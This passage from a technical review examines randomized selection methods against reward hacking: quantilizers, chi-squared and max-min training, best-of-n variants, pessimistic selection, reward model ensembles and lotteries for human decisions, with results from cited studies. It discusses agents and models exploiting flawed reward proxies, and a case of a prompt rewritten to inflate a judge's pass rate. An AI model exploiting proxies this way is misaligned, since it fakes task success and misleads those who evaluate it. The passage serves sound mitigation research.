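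A modest bonus protects only against exploits that earn slightly more reward than honest actions. Suppose there are 100 honest actions with equal rewards and one exploit whose reward is higher by $g$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent picks the exploit 7% of the time if $g$ is 0.2, but more than 99% of the time if $g$ is 1.

In tasks with many steps, the probability of reaching an exploit also depends on how many routes lead to it, as in the earlier softmax example. If actions have predictable effects, the probability of a whole sequence of actions is proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, where $R$ is its total reward. The probability of reaching the exploit is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it.

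The gridworld shows how randomizing at every step differs from making a single random draw. With four goal tiles, the softmax agent, which randomized at every step, earned an average true reward of 0.11, and its results varied by less than 0.001 between runs. Every run spent most of its time on the corrupt tile, so picking one of the 100 runs at random would not have helped. The quantilizing agent averaged up to 0.77, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Its results varied more because each run committed to one tile, and most runs did well while some failed completely.

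Random actions during training can help an agent find exploits. In *QeRL* (2025), storing a language model's weights at lower precision made its answers more varied, and its reward then rose faster in training. The researchers attribute the faster rise to better exploration. They did not test for exploits, but a more varied model will usually produce rare patterns more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce any that exploit the reward.

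### Penalties on distance from a base policy

Like a quantilizer, a penalty on distance from a trusted base policy relies on that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ under the base policy. The two can still differ arbitrarily in situations that the base policy never reaches. In traffic, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but this need not hold if cars stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, which hardly anyone does.

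They differ from ordinary language model training in what they penalize. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. But small changes in action can add up over a long task. In glucose control, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy*, the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with

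$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0) = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)} - 1,$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are the occupancies of combination $x$ under the new and base policies. Squaring makes it much more costly to do often what the base policy does rarely.

A 0.01-quantilizer has a $\chi^2$ divergence of at most 99. The table adds this limit to the earlier comparison for a single decision.

| Exploit's reference probability | Highest probability under a cap of 100 | Under a $\chi^2$ limit of 99 | Under a KL limit of 4.6 |
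|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |

A $\chi^2$ limit also rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier numerical example, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100 million.

The next table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. For the language model, each answer counts as one decision, so the occupancy and action penalties are the same.

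| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

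Policies trained with the $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy outperformed the base policy in every environment. They achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11% in pandemic control. Penalizing actions instead of occupancy hardly helped in pandemic or glucose control.

These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Someone who has only the proxy can't choose the strength this way. The theory suggests a value, but that value depends on $r$, which is also unknown.

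The experiments did not include a quantilizer, so they don't show whether it works better than the $\chi^2$ penalty. The two methods are closely related, because the best policy for a single decision under the $\chi^2$ penalty is also random. It multiplies each option's base probability by a factor that rises linearly with the proxy score, and drops options below a cut-off. With a KL penalty the factor rises exponentially, while a quantilizer uses the same factor for every option above its threshold.

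### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption of a known correlation but train the agent for the worst true reward that fits it. Rescale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

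where $Z$ is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nobody knows $Z$, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how low its average can fall when the policy changes. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R] \;\ge\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[P]^2}.$$

Their *max-min* method trains the agent to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

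The same bound applies to random draws. For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores, the table gives the guaranteed change in true reward compared with the base policy, in standard deviations.

| Selection rule | $r = 0.4$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top half | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Random draw from the top tenth | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Random draw from the top hundredth | −7.7 | −1.8 |
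| Top scorer of 1,000 equally likely options | −27.5 | −10.8 |

Drawing at random has a much better guarantee than taking the top scorer. But if the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward, even a draw from the top half could do worse than the base policy. These are worst cases, and the average result may be much better.

Liu and colleagues tested max-min training in the same five environments, again with five seeds. The table compares it with the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. A score of 0 matches the base policy, and the scales differ between environments.

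| Environment | True reward: penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: penalty | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-min training improved the worst case and earned a higher true reward than the base policy in all five environments. The penalty earned a lower true reward than the base policy in pandemic control, but a higher one than max-min training in traffic, language model training and tomato watering. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because the penalty's setting was chosen using the true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose the max-min setting by its worst case.

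Some of the improvement comes from measuring the agent's distance from the base policy more accurately. Both methods train a second network to estimate how much more often the agent visits each situation than the base policy does. Training this network longer also improved the penalty's worst case, from −19,600 to −13,500 in traffic and from −27.5 to −8.8 in glucose control. In the tomato gridworld, it raised the worst case to −1.1, better than with max-min training, although that figure excludes situations the base policy never reached.

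All the worst cases in the table are negative, while the base policy scores 0 by definition. By this measure, plain imitation would have been safer than any of these trained agents. Training on the proxy did increase true reward, but the correlation assumption alone did not guarantee the increase.

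## Experiments on choosing among language model outputs

A language model gives different responses to the same prompt, so people can draw many responses and keep one. This needs no further training. Argmax selection and random choice can both use the same candidates and scores. The proxy is usually a reward model, and the reference policy is the language model itself.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

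*Best-of-n* has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ responses independently from the reference policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

*Soft best-of-n* changes only the last step. If response $i$ has score $r_i$, the rule returns it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

This is the exponential mechanism applied to a random pool, with $\lambda$ as an inverse temperature. The rule approaches a single draw from the reference policy as $\lambda$ goes to 0, and best-of-n as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3, the rule picks the top one 67% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\lambda = 3$.

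To see how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy, rank all possible responses by proxy percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. The winner of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

It is 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 3.6 for $n = 100$. If the set of possible responses is finite, this is an upper bound, a result that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit to Beirami and colleagues in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

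Best-of-n also has a cap like a quantilizer's. A response can win only if it is in the pool, so no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Soft best-of-n has a lower cap. If all scores lie within a range of width $B$, the argument that Aminian and colleagues use to bound the KL divergence limits the factor to

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda B}}.$$

With $\lambda B = 3$, this cap is 7 for ten candidates and never exceeds about 20, however large the pool. The cap for best-of-n keeps growing with $n$.

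### Redrawing until the score looks good

Someone who picks a response at random, dislikes its score and draws again is no longer sampling from the original distribution. Drawing $k$ times and keeping the highest scorer is best-of-$k$ sampling, whatever rule produced the draws. If a fraction $s$ of draws are exploits and exploits outscore everything else, the final choice is an exploit with probability $1-(1-s)^k$. When 3% of draws are exploits, that probability reaches 60% after 30 draws. Someone who draws 30 times from the top ten candidates in a fixed pool and keeps the best result ends up with the top scorer 96% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to retraining a model with new seeds until its score is satisfactory.

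Redrawing until a response scores above a fixed threshold returns a random draw from all responses above that threshold. This makes the method a quantilizer whose $q$ is the share of responses above the threshold, but only if people set the threshold beforehand and keep to it. If they raise it each time a response passes easily, $q$ shrinks and the method approaches argmax selection.

People can also select among prompts instead of responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the best score is argmax selection, even if each response is a random draw.

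### How true reward changes with the number of draws

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile $u$. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As $n$ grows, this average depends on a smaller part of the ranking. Best-of-64 returns a response from the top 1.1% about half the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of responses can change $V(n)$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of true reward. If $\delta$ is 0.1%, the limit is 1% of the range for $n = 10$ and 63% for $n = 1{,}000$. Success with ten draws is therefore weak evidence that a thousand draws will also succeed.

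Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, $V(n)$ either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. This leaves four possible patterns, which they distinguish by the slope of true reward at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

| Pattern | Slope at the lowest proxy scores | Slope at the highest proxy scores | True reward as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
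| Steady improvement | Up | Up | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down | Down | Falls |

The theorem needs a further condition. Its proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. In one counterexample, $Q(u) = 2 + u - 2u^{10} + u^{100}$, and $V(n)$ rises from 2.33 at $n = 1$ to 2.35 at $n = 2$, falls to 1.64 near $n = 58$, and climbs back to 1.93 by $n = 1{,}000$. Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, in which $V(n)$ changes direction no more often than $Q$ does. The claim of a single turning point is therefore correct if true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. When true reward rises to a single peak and then falls, people can safely stop increasing $n$ at the first decline. That decline can come immediately, because the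 peak may be at a lower percentile than a single draw reaches on average.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-n with a random number of responses. That number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. The method still picks the highest-scoring response in the pool.

The advantage of Best-of-Poisson is theoretical. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the smallest possible KL divergence for its average proxy score, but sampling from it directly would require a sum over every possible response. If the scores are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 of that minimum divergence with only one parameter.

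*HedgeTune*, their tuning method, looks for the setting at which true reward peaks. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds where the derivative of true reward is zero. For best-of-n, this means solving

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-n, the derivative of expected true reward with respect to $\lambda$ is the average covariance between true reward and proxy percentile within a pool, with candidates weighted by their probability of selection. Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases expected true reward as long as higher proxy scores tend to go with better responses among the candidates likely to be selected.

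In a worked example, the true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is the proxy percentile. It is scaled to a maximum of 1 and peaks near the 92nd percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is 0.19 at $n = 1$, 0.68 at $n = 12$ or 13, 0.27 at $n = 100$, and 0.03 at $n = 1{,}000$. Soft selection from a very large pool reaches about 0.67 at its best setting, so the two rules perform almost equally well here when tuned. HedgeTune found the correct setting for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. The turning-point theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and simple estimates for that rule were numerically unstable.

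### Tests with flawed and trained reward models

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy that agreed with them except at the top, where the proxy score fell as the true reward rose. They measured success as the probability that the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's.

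When the proxy was wrong only on the top 5% of responses, soft selection at its best $\lambda$ did about 10% better than best-of-n from about $n = 50$ onwards. But the comparison used the same $n$ for both methods and tuned only soft selection. Best-of-n with a smaller $n$ would also have avoided much of the damage, so the gain shows the benefit of weaker selection rather than of randomness. The result also comes from a single prompt.

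Their second test used reward models with errors that arose in training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and an established reward model provided the true scores. They trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from the established model. They corrupted a quarter of the labels in some training sets and ran each set-up with four seeds.

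Reward hacking was more common with corrupted labels and with less training data. Where it occurred, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ matched but did not exceed the peak true reward of best-of-n, then stayed almost level as $n$ grew. In some runs, selecting by the proxy lowered true reward from the start, so the best policy was to pick a response at random. In others, true reward fell or stayed flat for small $n$ and rose for large $n$.

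All the models are small by current standards, and the "true" reward is a model's score. The larger practical obstacle is that tuning $\lambda$ requires some true scores, and someone who has them can also use them to choose $n$.

### Soft selection or fewer draws

Aminian and colleagues ran a similar test with a one-billion-parameter model and questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, using a language model judge as the true reward. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse for large $n$, and soft selection reduced the decline. In their theory, the upper bound on the loss is smallest for best-of-n when the proxy is accurate and for an intermediate $\lambda$ when it is not, but they do not compare the losses themselves.

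Gui and colleagues made the most useful comparison, testing soft selection against drawing fewer responses. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt, five tasks with checkable answers, and 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For one rule, they used half of the data to decide whether to limit $n$ and how far, and the other half to measure the result. The table gives the gain in correct answers over best-of-32, in percentage points.

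| Rule | All 65 combinations | Six combinations with a misleading top |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller $n$ where the data call for it | 0.85 | 9.2 |
| Soft selection by rank | 0.68 | 9.2 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two rules over all combinations is −0.03 to 0.36 points. This includes zero, so there is no evidence that randomizing the choice has any benefit beyond that of using a smaller pool.

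Serious failures were rare in these data. The top eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing computer programs. In three of those, best-of-n made results worse from the second draw onwards, and a single random response was correct more often than the one chosen from 32, by 17.1, 16.5 and 7.6 percentage points. The 7.6-point gap occurred with a reward model of 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

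People cannot tell from the scores alone where limiting $n$ will help. Gui and colleagues tried to predict this with several measures. One based on the correctness of the top-scoring responses ranked a case where limiting $n$ helped above one where it did not 98% of the time. The reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses did so 97% of the time. The spread of the scores, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers, did so 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

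### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much any selection rule can achieve with an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on responses from the reference policy, and let true reward lie between 0 and 1. They compare the rule with a good target policy $\pi^*$, whose *coverage* is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

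A high $C$ means that the reference policy $\pi_0$ rarely produces the responses that the target prefers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to $n$ times as likely, which, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, can increase the average error by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is lowest at about 740 draws, where it is 0.41. The best possible guarantee for any rule is about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 here. They also prove that best-of-n cannot reach that rate in general, even with the ideal $n$. It can come close if no response is much more likely under the target than under the reference policy.

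Their alternative gives each response the weight

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The rule draws a pool to find the cut-off $c$ at which the weights average 1. It then goes through fresh responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. This approximates the optimal policy under a $\chi^2$ penalty, the same kind of penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used for agents. They call the rule pessimistic because it limits reliance on responses that the reference policy seldom produces, where the proxy may be badly wrong. But it is also a random draw, and its guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows.

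In their test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of pessimistic selection did not fall. Two later papers, each sharing an author with the first, are less favourable to pessimistic selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did better or needed fewer draws. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider pessimistic selection too conservative because it treats all unfamiliar responses alike.

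Sriraman and Block attribute part of the disagreement to how success is measured. They use the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen response is better than one from the reference policy. If the proxy seldom misjudges pairs of typical responses, best-of-n with the right $n$ is optimal by this measure, but it can still fail when $n$ is too large. They therefore penalize giving any response more than $M$ times its reference probability, a softer form of the quantilizer's cap, and prove that the resulting method does not get worse with more draws.

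### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues penalize unusual responses instead of choosing at random. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts these features badly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score and return the response with the highest result.

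They tested this with a three-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 responses per problem. They trained the penalty network only on problems from the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard tests other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all values of $n$ and the accuracy at $n = 512$, in percent.

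| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty prevented much of the decline and also raised the peak, which soft selection did not do in the tests above. The penalty can raise the peak because it changes the ranking, while soft selection only follows the existing ranking less closely. On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. This suggests that the reward model was poor on those tasks, and the result may not hold for a better one. A typical response can also be an exploit if the language model produces that exploit often.

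### Several reward models

Another way to use extra information is to score each response with several reward models, combine its scores by taking the average or the lowest, and return the response with the highest combined score. Gui and colleagues cite Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) as evidence that such ensembles reduce some kinds of overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give their conclusion in the title *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

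Shared errors limit the benefit of using the lowest score. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a particular exploit. The lowest score is too high only when all five overrate it, which happens once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% of cases if they all make the same errors. Using one of the five at random gives 10% either way, so using the lowest score is at least as safe against this exploit and may be far safer. However, it can also reject a good response that one model underrates.

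Reward models often start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same preferences, so they are likely to share errors, as did D'Amour and colleagues' models that shared a pretraining seed. Retraining only the last stage with new seeds may therefore produce several reward models that make the same errors.

### Comparisons at equal proxy score

Soft selection usually has a lower average proxy score than best-of-n from the same pool, so a fair test of whether randomness helps would compare them at equal average proxy scores. None of the experiments on language model outputs described above does this. Khalaf and colleagues and Aminian and colleagues compare the rules at the same $n$, and Huang and colleagues do the same with their pessimistic rule. Gui and colleagues hold the pool of candidates fixed but not the proxy score. The results of Yu and colleagues in the table above include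 no randomized rule. The worked example of Khalaf and colleagues comes closest, because it plots true reward against KL divergence.

The formulas allow the missing comparison in a simple case, where the proxy score is a percentile and every rule is set so that the responses it picks average the 99th percentile. The last two columns give the chance of returning an exploit when exploits have the highest scores and make up one in 10,000 responses or one in 50.

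| Rule | Setting | KL divergence | Exploits are 0.01% of responses | Exploits are 2% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n = 99$ | 3.61 | 0.99% | 86% |
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | $\lambda = 100$ | 3.61 | 1.00% | 86% |
| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu = 99$ | 3.61 | 1.00% | 86% |
| Pessimistic selection | Cut-off at the 97th percentile | 3.70 | 0.67% | 89% |
| Quantilizer | $q = 0.02$ | 3.91 | 0.50% | 100% |

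Soft selection and best-of-n are almost identical here, which fits the finding that a smaller $n$ works as well as a softer choice. The risk depends on how the rule spreads its probability over the top of the ranking, and making the choice random does not reduce it by itself. A quantilizer spreads its probability evenly, which halves the risk from very rare exploits compared with best-of-n, but it always selects an exploit once exploits fill the whole group it draws from. In this example, it is safer than best-of-n as long as exploits make up less than about 1.6% of the reference policy's responses.

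## Decisions about people: gaming, arbitrary outcomes and lotteries

People can change their behavior in response to how they are selected, whereas a language model's outputs stay the same however one chooses among them. When a bank, employer or research funder decides by a score, applicants learn what raises it, and some raise it without becoming better borrowers, employees or researchers. The selection rule therefore affects how many people exploit the proxy.

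Theorists call this problem *strategic classification* and model it as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each applicant then decides whether it is worth changing the features the rule uses, without improving their real qualifications. Most of this work assumes a deterministic rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, allow the rule to accept people with some probability. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, credits them as the first to highlight the role of randomness.

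### When a random rule deters gaming

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the rule accepts someone with score $x$, and let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$. If acceptance is worth 1, an applicant games the score when

$$f(x') - f(x) > c(x,x').$$

At the cutoff of a fixed rule, the left side jumps from 0 to 1. A random rule can make the jump smaller.

In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half of the applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2, the highest possible score. Faking a 2 costs 0.5. If the rule accepts only people with a 2, every unqualified applicant fakes one, so the rule accepts everybody and is right half the time. No other fixed rule does better. A random rule that always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 half the time is right 75% of the time, because faking a 2 now gains no more than it costs.

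If faking a 2 costs $c < 1$, the best random rule accepts a 1 with probability $1-c$ and is right with probability $(1+c)/2$.

| Cost of faking the high score | Accuracy of the best fixed rule | Accuracy of the best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Randomizing therefore helps when faking costs something, but less than acceptance is worth. In that range, the random rule still accepts some unqualified people by luck, but fewer than would get in by gaming a fixed rule. If faking is free, only giving everyone the same chance prevents it, and if faking costs as much as acceptance is worth, a fixed rule already prevents it.

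Raising the cutoff of a fixed rule can often deal with gaming. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 100, that people with at least 50 are qualified, and that each point someone adds to their score uses up a third of the benefit of acceptance. With a cutoff of 52, people with 50 or 51 raise their scores to reach it, but people with 49 would gain nothing by doing so. The rule makes no errors, so no random rule can be more accurate. The first example had no room for a higher cutoff.

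But the cutoff of 52 makes qualified people spend effort to prove what their original scores already showed. Braverman and Garg define *efficiency* as accuracy minus the average effort that qualified people spend on this. If all 100 scores are equally common, the fixed rule has an accuracy of 100% and an efficiency of 99%. A random rule could instead accept a third of the people with 49, two thirds of those with 50, and everyone above. Nobody has a reason to game this rule, so its efficiency equals its accuracy, which is 99.3%.

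They prove that some rule that nobody games always has the highest possible efficiency, provided that lowering one's score is free and that moving in several steps never costs less than moving directly. Given any rule $f$, the proof builds a new one,

$$g(x) = \max_y\,\{f(y) - c(x,y)\},$$

which gives each applicant their best chance of acceptance under $f$ after subtracting the cost of getting it. A qualified applicant loses no more in acceptance probability than they save in effort, and any loss for an unqualified applicant makes the rule more accurate.

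Such a rule is hard to stick to. Once everyone has reported honestly, the decision-maker would do better to accept the people who look qualified and reject the rest. Applicants who expect this will game the score. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this problem, so such rules work only if the decision-maker is committed to them. The law may also require identical outcomes for identical applicants. When many colleges select from the same applicants, each college has little reason to randomize for the benefit of all.

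Their alternative is to give the decision-maker noisier information. If the decision-maker sees only a noisy score, acceptance is uncertain even with a fixed cutoff, and the decision-maker has no more precise score to use instead. In some of their examples, the noise raises accuracy and also equalizes it between two groups that differ in how easily they can game the score.

### Mixing several rules

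A decision-maker can also publish several rules and draw one at random for each applicant. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) points out that the best mixture can't be worse than the best fixed rule, since a fixed rule is a mixture that always draws the same rule. The paper identifies three ways a mixture can be better. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to an applicant and the decision-maker uses each of two rules half the time, so that passing only one of them is worth 50 on average.

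- *Dilution:* if passing either rule costs 30 but passing both costs 120, an applicant games only one and gets in half the time.
- *Deterrence:* if passing either rule costs 70, it would be worth gaming a fixed rule but not the mixture.
- *Settling:* someone who already passes one rule, and would have to spend 70 to pass both, accepts a 50% chance.

These effects also stop qualified people from getting around a rule that wrongly rejects them. The mixture beats the average accuracy of its two rules only if, overall, it stops more unqualified people than qualified ones. To beat the best fixed rule, it must also make up for any extra errors its component rules make on their own. In one artificial example, the mixture lowers the error rate from 43% to 34%, and in another from 61% to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. On three real datasets, equal mixtures of two decision trees beat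 the best single tree when gaming was moderately difficult. Adding more trees helped little.

Choosing randomly among near-optimal models does not deter applicants from using a trick that works on all of them. To deter gaming, the draw must also come after applicants have made their choices. If one model is drawn and then used for years, applicants can learn to game it, although a single draw limits other risks better than repeated draws do.

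Keeping a fixed rule secret also creates uncertainty. Secrecy can lower or raise the error rate, according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. Geary and Gouk find that it can work better than a published mixture while applicants act alone, but loses its advantage once they share a few observations of who got in. Sharing observations of a published mixture reveals only the odds, which applicants already know.

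### Small influence on the outcome

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007), which introduced the exponential mechanism, gives a more general reason why random choice can encourage honesty. If changing one person's report hardly changes the probability of any outcome, that person has little to gain by lying.

Suppose the rule is $\eta$-differentially private, as defined earlier, and each outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to the person. A false report then multiplies the person's expected benefit by at most $e^\eta$, so the person gains at most $e^\eta - 1$, or about 0.01 when $\eta = 0.01$. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) calls a rule approximately truthful if nobody can gain more than a small set amount by misreporting, whatever the others report. For a random rule, this means the average gain.

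This suits collective decisions, such as setting one price for everyone or choosing where to build a hospital. It is much less useful for deciding who gets a job, because it limits the influence of honest reports as much as false ones. If an unqualified applicant has a 10% chance and $\eta$ is 0.01, good qualifications would raise that chance to at most 10.1%. Making qualified people five times as likely to succeed as unqualified people requires an $\eta$ of at least 1.6, and the guarantee then allows large gains from lying. Braverman and Garg avoid this difficulty by assuming that applicants lose something by faking a qualification but not by having one.

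### Lotteries among shortlisted candidates

Some institutions already select people or projects partly by lot. *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, names two research funders that do this, the Health Research Council of New Zealand and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, but gives no data on how applicants responded.

In theory, a lottery should weaken the incentive to inflate scores but not remove it. Suppose a funder has 20 grants and 40 proposals that reviewers consider about equally good. If the funder ranks them and takes the top 20, a slightly better score at the cutoff raises an applicant's chance from 0 to 100%. If it draws among all 40, the largest jump is from 0 to 50%, at the edge of the pool, and a higher score doesn't help a proposal already in the pool. If the effort needed to inflate a score is proportional to the points gained, halving the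 jump halves the number of points an applicant would be willing to add to reach it.

Osterloh and Frey argue in *Dealing With Randomness* that random choice works against corruption if the candidates are carefully selected first. The University of Basel adopted such a system in 1718, after powerful families had interfered with the appointment of professors. If there were more than three eligible candidates, the university divided the electors by lot into three groups. Each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final lottery chose among the nominees. A family that controlled one group had only a one-in-three chance of success, and it couldn't know in advance which electors would be grouped together. But Berger and colleagues caution that historical cases like this cannot establish cause and effect.

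For better evidence, they ran an experiment with 864 students in groups of six. Everyone took a general-knowledge quiz. The leader was the top scorer in some groups, a random pick from the top three in others, and a random pick from all six in the rest. Each leader then chose among four ways of dividing money, from equal shares to 370 units for the leader and 10 for each follower. The table shows how many leaders chose one of the two most selfish options. Overconfident leaders are those who overestimated their own quiz scores.

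| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices by overconfident leaders | By other leaders | By all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Random pick from the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Random pick from all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues emphasize the first column, where drawing from the top three greatly reduced selfish choices. But selfish choices became more common among the other leaders, and the total barely changed. The draw also selected less competent leaders, who answered about three and a half more questions correctly than their followers, compared with about seven more for top scorers.

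Berger, Osterloh and Rost (2020), in *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness*, tested whether a lottery changes who enters a competition. They asked 420 students to add numbers and let them choose between a fixed payment per correct answer and a competition with one winner. When the best performer won, 14% of women and 49% of men entered. When a lottery among the top three picked the winner, 41% of women and 48% of men entered.

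The lottery appears to have diluted the quality of entrants, although they conclude that it did not. In their own figures, the number of entrants with above-average scores was almost unchanged, at 29 under pure competition and 28 with the lottery, but the number with below-average scores rose from 15 to 33. The shortlist filters out some of these weaker entrants, so the quality of the winners need not fall as much.

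Participants in these experiments could not fake a score, so the results concern confidence, selfishness and willingness to compete, not gaming. The evidence that lotteries reduce gaming still comes from theory and simulations.

### How often the choice of model decides the outcome

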